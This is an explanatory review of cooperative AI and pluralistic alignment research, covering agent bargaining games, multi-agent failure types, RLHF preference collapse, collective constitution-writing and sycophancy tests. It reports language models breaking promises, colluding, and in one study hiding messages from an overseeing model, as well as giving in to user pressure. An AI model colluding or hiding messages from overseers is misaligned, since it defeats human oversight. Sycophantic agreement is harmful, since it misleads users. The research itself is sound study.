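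The last column matters most for loyal agents. People will presumably prefer an assistant that gets more for them, and in the unchanged games this preference removes the little cooperation there was. With a mediator, a contract or a long relationship with the same partner, the same preference makes cooperation nearly universal.

Even when the average score is high, one principal can be badly served. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56% and Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning switched off, averaged 114%. A score can exceed 100% because contracts include payments from one player to another. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice", so it might have served Ana badly if it had been negotiating for her.

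But Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points, which did not represent any person's wishes. The same is true of the second experiment, although it was motivated by agents that work for people. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent with access to someone's bank account must put that person's interests first. Its owner would not want it to give the money to charity, even for the greater good.

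In the game, two copies of the same model cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each leftover chip earns 5. A player can promise to supply chips for some of the other's moves, but nothing forces it to keep the promise. Six models played on 80 boards, and on average they broke 32% of these promises. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

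Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. A program carried out the agreed payments, and a player who could not pay scored nothing. The players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal 79% of the time, up from 61%.

The form of the contract mattered. When the agreement stayed in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each turn, both players finished only 46% of the time, less often than with no contract. They seem to have relied too much on the agreement and stopped making the further trades they needed.

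On boards where only one player could finish alone, the automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68%, but the stronger player made no significant gain. An agent that put its own principal first would have asked for something in return.

These results support the claim that enforceable agreements help agents with separate goals. But both experiments used small games and models that companies have since replaced, and in Wyse and colleagues' game each model met only copies of itself. Neither experiment tested whether an agent can work out what its principal wants while bargaining with somebody else's agent. In both games, software enforced the agreements by carrying out the payments. Under the ordinary-language contracts, the software relied on another model to interpret the agreement, and Wyse and colleagues describe that model's interpretations as highly accurate. Real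 agents would need a court, a company or some other authority that both principals accept to enforce theirs.

### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. In one experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the US convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of moving left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination is most likely when a single principal uses several agents for one task.

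Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. One example is when both assistants grab the hot water. Hammond and colleagues describe a test by other researchers in which groups of language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best models, the shared resource survived only 54% of the time.

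This definition covers waste but not unfairness. If Ana's assistant grabs while Ben's holds back, she gets 5 and he gets nothing. None of the other three outcomes would help Ben without hurting Ana, so this does not count as conflict.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. German petrol stations began to use pricing algorithms widely in 2017. A study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that the algorithms raised profit margins by 9% in markets with competition, and by 28% in those with two sellers. The algorithms, which had apparently learned not to undercut each other, each served their owner well but made drivers pay more.

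Collusion can also harm the agents' own principals. Several proposals for making AI safe use one system to check another, and they fail if the two systems cooperate against the people in charge. In another study in the report, GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time in passing hidden messages to a second model without the overseeing model noticing.

### Cooperation at somebody else's expense

If AI agents become better at cooperating, they may use this ability against people outside the group, as Dafoe and colleagues themselves point out. Criminals cooperate through anonymous markets, and companies can cooperate to fix prices. Some of these skills are also useful for coercion, since an agent that understands what others fear and can make binding commitments is well equipped to threaten them.

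Suppose Chloe moves into a third flat on the same tank, and everyone gets 3 if all three hold back. Ana's and Ben's assistants sign a contract to empty the tank before Chloe wakes up, which gives Ana and Ben 4 each and leaves Chloe with nothing. The total falls from 9 to 8, even though each assistant is loyal to its principal and makes that principal better off.

In reply, Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate usually benefit society. They give three reasons. First, cooperation directly benefits those who take part, and when many people can take part, these gains will often exceed the harm to outsiders. Second, improvements in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone makes them. Third, in both biology and history, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller, predatory ones.

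The reply depends on the words "widely shared". If Chloe has no assistant, she can't bargain at all. If she has one as good as the others, it could pay Ana and Ben $1.25 each to keep her share of the hot water. They would then have 4.25 each and she would have 0.5, which brings the total back to 9 and leaves all three better off than if the other two shut her out. But Chloe would be paying most of what her hot water is worth to stop her neighbours from taking it, so equal skill at bargaining does not protect someone who starts from a weak position.

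The historical argument is weaker still, because a large group can succeed by exploiting people outside it, as empires have done. Dafoe and colleagues leave the question open. They ask researchers to look for abilities that help cooperation more than coercion, and suggest that contracts may be safer than one-sided commitments because everyone bound by a contract has to agree to it. Chloe could then refuse a contract that would bind her, but Ana and Ben could still make one between themselves that harms her.

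The Cooperative AI Foundation has funded some of this work, including a project on how to measure AI agents' ability to coerce others. Another project studies whether training data can make agents more likely to acquire goals such as spite.

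## Pluralistic alignment: one model for people who disagree

In the simplest models of Cooperative AI, each agent has its own principal, but a single chatbot model answers millions of people, many of whom disagree with each other. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argued that such a model should be pluralistic, meaning "capable of representing a diverse set of human values and perspectives". They objected that training on people's ratings usually fits a model to an average preference and treats the differences between raters as noise. They defined three kinds of pluralism, and most later work uses their terms.

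### Three ways to answer a question that splits a town

Suppose 60% of a town's residents want to close the centre to cars and 40% want to keep it open, and they all use the same chatbot.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A steerably pluralistic model adopts a particular perspective when asked and answers accordingly. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is.

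| Kind of pluralism | What the chatbot does | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives everyone who asks the case for closing the centre and the case for keeping it open | Leaving out one of the two |
| Steerable | Argues for whichever side the user names | Arguing for closure whatever the user asks for |
| Distributional | Over 100 separate conversations, supports closure in about 60 and opposes it in about 40 | Supporting closure in 98 |

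One model can't easily do all of this at once. If it always presents both cases, it never supports just one, so it can't match the 60 to 40 split.

The exact split matters only for distributional pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic answer could be the same if residents divided 90 to 10, which risks making a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. With distributional pluralism, a resident who asks twice may get contradictory advice, and the model repeats harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating a population, such as testing a survey before sending it to real people. With steerable pluralism, somebody has to decide which perspectives the model may adopt, and a model asked to speak for a broad group may fall back on a stereotype.

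### Before and after alignment training

Developers first train a base language model to predict text written by many people. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which is called post-training or alignment training. Sorensen and colleagues suspected that this second stage reduces distributional pluralism. Predicting text encourages a model to give each answer about as often as people write it, but post-training does not.

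They tested this on 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion surveys, and on a 120-item personality test. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave to each answer letter with the share of people who had chosen that answer. They measured the difference using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The table gives the distance before and after alignment training for some of the models.

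| Model | US survey answers | Japanese survey answers | Personality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma (7B) | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The aligned version was further from the human answers in every case except GPT-3 on the personality test. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they could not confirm that the earlier version was the base model for the later one. Every model, including the base models, was further from both the American and Japanese respondents than the two groups were from each other, a distance of 0.26.

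Distributional pluralism can fall while Overton pluralism rises. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to base and aligned versions of Llama 2, asking each question five times. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers varied from one attempt to the next. The aligned model was more consistent and far more often presented both sides. Its answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model, and most of what they left out from the base model's answers was unhelpful. This is probably an improvement for someone who wants advice about the town centre, but it does not help a researcher who wants to simulate the town's residents.

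### Newer models

Later studies found the same loss of distributional pluralism in newer models. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven sets of questions. The tuned version matched the target distribution less well in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn. On the international survey questions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance) rose from about 0.09 in the base models to 0.27 in the tuned models for both Gemma and Qwen.

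*Spectrum Tuning* also found that instruction tuning can make models less steerable. In tasks such as predicting a person's next survey answer from their earlier ones, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only seven. To counter this, the paper trains a base model on varied tasks that have many valid answers, using many samples of how people actually respond. On data not used in training, these models matched or beat the base model's distributions in 20 of 21 comparisons, though they generally did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on standard tests of ability.

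A model may estimate accurately how opinion divides without reflecting that division in its own answers. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested this with 59 questions about the economy from a US survey. In one task, a model answered many times as if it were a respondent. In the other, it estimated the percentage of people who chose each answer. They measured the error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey. For a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, alignment training raised the error on the first task from 27% to 43%, but lowered it on the second from 22% to 19%. An aligned chatbot might therefore report correctly that the town divides 60 to 40, yet support closure nearly every time someone asks for its view.

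The aligned models also exaggerated differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their true size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, and that the gap widened over successive generations of Qwen. Whether this holds for the most capable models is unknown, because their developers do not release the base versions.

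These comparisons don't isolate the effect of one-sided training, but *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) does, by training GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of each of six cultural divides, such as individualism against collectivism. The trained side soon became the models' usual answer. With more training, the models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to. On most of the questions where this happened, they could no longer tell which answer expressed the opposing view. Less often, they recognised that answer but still did not give it.

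Dierking and colleagues then gave the Llama models a little training in recognising which answer belonged to which side. Steerability rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their usual answer. This links recognition and steerability but does not prove that losing one caused the loss of the other. It also suggests that a developer can give a model a default view without making it useless to people who disagree. The experiment exaggerates the problem, since real developers train for many aims at once, but it points to a plausible cause of lost steerability.

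### How one reward can erase 40% of the people

Part of the narrowing comes from the mathematics of learning from human feedback. Suppose raters compare two answers, one for closing the town centre and one against it, and 60% of them prefer the first. The usual reward model assumes that

P(first preferred to second) = e^r(first) / (e^r(first) + e^r(second)),

where r is an answer's reward. To fit the ratings, the gap between the two rewards must be ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

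The reward model still contains the 60 to 40 split. Training then adjusts the chatbot to maximize its reward minus a penalty for moving away from how it answered before. The penalty is a number β, the regularization strength, multiplied by a standard measure of how far the answers have moved. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

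If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer at first, the odds in favour of closure become 1.5^(1/β). With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot supports closure about 98% of the time. With β at 1, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1 and the chatbot matches the raters. With β at 0.05, the chatbot gives the minority's answer about three times in 10,000.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They note that without the penalty, a majority of 51% is enough to make a model give the majority's answer every time. This can occur even with good data and a reward model that captures people's preferences perfectly, because the model is trained to give the answer with the highest reward. The penalty also preserves some of the chatbot's earlier bias.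 If the chatbot had originally opposed closure 90% of the time, the same training would leave it supporting closure about 87% of the time instead of 98%.

Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that favours varied answers, so that the best solution reproduces the split in the reward model. In tests on two small models, it reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer choose a target split and set how strongly to pull the model towards it. With a target of 60 to 40, the chatbot would support closure about 90% of the time if the target and the usual solution had equal weight, and about 68% of the time if the target had nine tenths of the weight. Either method can keep the chatbot giving the minority's answer some of the time, but the second requires somebody to choose the target.

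These fixes can't recover the information that pooling removes. The reward model would look the same whether 60 raters always favoured closure and 40 always opposed it, or all 100 were unsure and leaned slightly towards it, even though the raters disagree with each other only in the first case.

### When somebody has to decide

A chatbot can describe both views about the cars, but the town must still either close its centre to them or keep it open. Companies face similar decisions about how their models behave. When users ask about a risky diet, a chatbot can answer in full, answer with a warning, or refuse. A company that wants one rule for everyone has to choose one of these, even though its users disagree.

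In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) propose using social choice theory, the study of methods for making group decisions, to guide three choices that developers now often make without much discussion: which people give feedback, what kind of feedback they give, and how to combine it. They also apply the theory to constitutional AI, which trains a model with feedback from another AI system guided by written principles. With this method, people don't have to rate every answer, but somebody still has to turn many people's views into one list of principles.

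The diet example shows why the method of combining feedback matters. Suppose 60% of people rank the full answer first, the warning second and refusal last, while the other 40% rank the warning first, refusal second and the full answer last. The full answer would beat each of the other options by 60 to 40 in a head-to-head vote. But if a company pools comparisons, with equal numbers for each pair, the warning wins 40% of its comparisons with the full answer and all of its comparisons with refusal, an average of 70%. The full answer wins only 60% of its comparisons. The usual reward model would therefore give the warning the highest reward, and training would push the chatbot towards it.

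Here the pooled reward overrides the majority instead of erasing the minority. That may be a good result, since the warning is everyone's first or second choice, but it follows from a formula that most developers chose for other reasons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that identifies when training methods provably violate properties that people want from a fair voting rule.

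Sorensen and colleagues had suggested making the choice of rule explicit. In what they call a jury-pluralistic benchmark, researchers estimate separately how much each member of a "jury" values an answer, then combine the values with a formula anyone can inspect. One family of formulas has a setting for how much inequality matters. Suppose Ana values one answer at 10 and Ben values it at 2, while both value another answer at 5. At one end of the setting, the formula averages the values and ranks the first answer higher, by 6 to 5. At the other end, it uses only the lowest value for each answer and ranks the second higher, by 5 to 2.

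Social choice theory requires developers to state which rule they are using and what they sacrifice by using it. It can't determine the setting or remove the difficulties in the household examples, where majority votes formed a cycle and Gibbard's theorem limited how far a rule could discourage lying.

### A thousand Americans write some rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI chatbot should follow. They chose the participants to resemble the US population in age, gender, income and region. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the results.

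The participants used Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's statements and can add their own, but can't reply to each other. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the organisers looked for statements that both groups supported. They merged similar ideas and reworded them as principles for constitutional AI. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles its own staff had written.

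About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research.

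Selecting statements that both groups supported resembles Yudkowsky's proposal to act only where people's wishes cohere, except that the organisers used people's actual votes instead of predicting what they would think after more reflection. Like his proposal, the method finds rules that nearly everyone accepts but doesn't resolve questions that divide the groups. If a question split people 60 to 40 along group lines, neither side's statement would make the list, and Anthropic would have to settle the question in some other way or leave it to the model.

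The participants also had limited authority. Anthropic and its partner decided to ask Americans, set the question, judged which statements were similar enough to merge, and wrote the final wording. Anthropic then decided how much of the result to use.

### Whose model is it?

Steerable pluralism often means serving one principal at a time. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes it as emphasising "user sovereignty". For example, in the method Adams, Hu and colleagues present in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), a user's profile gives a number from 0 to 1 for each of six moral values, including care, fairness and authority. A language model scores the possible answers on the same values, and a fixed rule selects the answer whose scores are closest to the profile. With seven levels for each value, the method can distinguish 117,649 profiles, but it uses only one for each answer.

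The single principal may also be an institution. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies steerable pluralism to organisations, each of which wants a model to follow its own policy.

This kind of pluralism works well when people can each have their own answer. If Ana wants an essay in favour of closing the town centre and Ben wants one against it, the same chatbot can satisfy both. Pluralism of this kind doesn't help with their shared thermostat, where steering the assistant towards Ana's values means steering it away from Ben's. The perspective a model adopts can also differ from its principal's. If Ana asks for the best case against her view, the model argues Ben's side while still working for Ana.

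Distributional pluralism requires someone to choose which population the chatbot should match. It could be the town, the country or everyone who uses the product, and these groups may divide differently over cars. People in the chosen population are not necessarily principals. Someone who answers a survey has not delegated anything to a chatbot that later imitates the results. If a company uses that chatbot to test an advertisement, the company is the principal and the respondents are a source of data.

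In their October 2026 survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani recommend answering two questions separately. The first is what the model should do about disagreement, which the three kinds of pluralism address. The second is whose judgments determine whether the model has succeeded. They call these people the human reference, which can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age group. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 were specific enough about both questions to place in a table, some in more than one cell.

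| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

These counts include only work that met strict rules, so they don't measure the whole field. But none of that work checked whether a model covers the range of reasonable views within a particular country or subgroup. Someone should check this before a company claims that its model represents, say, the opinions of older people in Kenya.

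How well a model appears to represent people can depend on which group it is compared with. Wu and Bodhwani point out that errors about different groups can cancel out. Suppose the town has two districts of equal size, and 90% of one and 30% of the other want to close the centre. Overall support is then 60%. A chatbot that put support at 30% in the first district and 90% in the second would match the overall figure exactly but misrepresent both districts.

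Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation for individual users as related to pluralistic alignment but separate from it, because predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a model represents the people around that user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) instead counts personalisation as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani's distinction is more useful for tracing the single-principal assumption, because a perfectly personalised chatbot serves many people, but its objective in each conversation comes from one person, as in an assistance game.

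The people used as a human reference also have no power over the system. LaCroix treats principals as a separate axis along which alignment can fail, alongside objectives and information. This axis includes "shareholders", such as developers and companies, and "stakeholders", the people a system affects. LaCroix argues that a system can have a well-specified objective and be easy to monitor, yet still be misaligned because it serves one group at another's expense.

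LaCroix's example is predictive policing, which uses records of past arrests to forecast crime. The communities it affects most have the least ability to correct it. Better survey data about those communities would help a developer predict their views, but would not let the communities change the system. LaCroix therefore regards alignment as a matter of governance, in which institutions keep asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve it. The argument is persuasive about who should have a say, but it leaves engineers with a lot of work. A community that wins the right to change a model's behaviour still needs a model that can change, and one-sided training can make a model less able to.

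### Norms for a role

Some critics think alignment should not be based on preferences at all, however many people's preferences a system considers. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people value. If Ben prefers the mild setting, we still don't know whether he cares about comfort, the heating bill or the climate, and he might not be willing to trade these against each other on a single scale. They also point out that the theory of rational choice does not determine which preferences deserve respect.

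They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as tutor or general-purpose assistant, and that the people with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on those norms. Different systems could then follow different norms and serve different ends. A chatbot run by the town council might have a duty to explain both sides of the traffic dispute without campaigning for either, while one run by a cycling club could argue openly for closure.

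An obvious reply is that agreeing on norms is another way of combining people's views. The residents may disagree about what the council's chatbot should do, just as they disagree about cars. Requiring everyone's consent lets one person block any rule, while requiring only a majority means the minority may lose again.

But people who disagree about an outcome can often agree on how someone in a given role should behave. The two sides in a lawsuit want opposite verdicts, yet both may accept that the judge should hear each of them and take no money from either. Ana and Ben could agree that the heating assistant must not change the temperature without telling them both. Relying on this kind of agreement seems to have an advantage over adding up preferences, especially for systems that serve the public. It solves less of the problem when the system has to divide something up, as the heating assistant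 does when it picks a temperature.

The rules that AI companies write for their models already resemble norms for a role, but the companies mostly write them on their own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the role to negotiate those rules.

### A chatbot that agrees with everyone

A chatbot could match the town's opinions perfectly without ever showing anyone a second point of view. Suppose it agrees with whoever is talking to it. It would support closure when talking to the 60% of residents who want it and oppose closure when talking to the other 40%. Its answers across the whole town would divide 60 to 40, so it would pass a test that compared only the totals.

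Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, think chatbots tend to fail this way in practice. Earlier research had found that training on human ratings makes models sycophantic: they tend to agree with the user at the expense of truth or balance. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a model also has to stay pluralistic during a conversation. They want it to acknowledge that a view is only one of several, to point out when the user's claim conflicts with other reasonable views or with evidence, and to change its position only for a reason.

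They tested this with 198 short conversations on subjects such as health, money and personal relationships. The user made a claim and asked for guidance, then insisted on agreement without adding any evidence or argument. In one conversation, the user called mandatory voting authoritarian and asked the model to agree, then told it not to present both sides. Three coders from outside the research team judged the answers.

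| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view under pressure | 73% | 81% |
| Changes of position made for a good reason | 18% | 11% |
| Changes of position that simply gave in | 49% | 62% |

The remaining changes of position fell in between. The models did best on factual disputes and worst on disputes about personal relationships, which no outside evidence could settle.

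The test supports the concern but probably exaggerates its size. Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote the conversations themselves to pressure the models. In a third of them the user's claim was broadly correct, so moving towards it was not necessarily a fault. The coders also classed unclear cases as giving in. Both models have since been replaced by their makers.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also combine their criteria into a single score, which is harder to interpret. They multiply marks for acknowledging other perspectives, pointing out the conflict and having a good reason, so an answer that lacks any one of these scores 0. They report an average of 0.21 for Claude, but say that only 11.6% of its second answers acknowledged that a view was partial. If every conversation counts, as the design implies, the average can't be higher than 0.116. The share of answers that moved towards the user doesn't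 depend on this score and is better evidence.

When Ana asks for an essay that argues her side, the chatbot is right to adapt to her, as a defender of steerable pluralism might say, because she knows what she is getting. The argument for adapting is less convincing when she asks whether her side is correct and the chatbot changes its answer because she repeats herself. A test that looks only at the final answers would miss this difference in what she asked for. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that tests of the whole range of answers are still necessary, and offer theirs as an addition.

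Their test also requires judging what counts as a good reason, and they acknowledge that people disagree about this too. One judge might accept only published research, while another might also accept personal experience or a community's traditions. They suggest scoring the same conversations by several standards and reporting how far the results differ.
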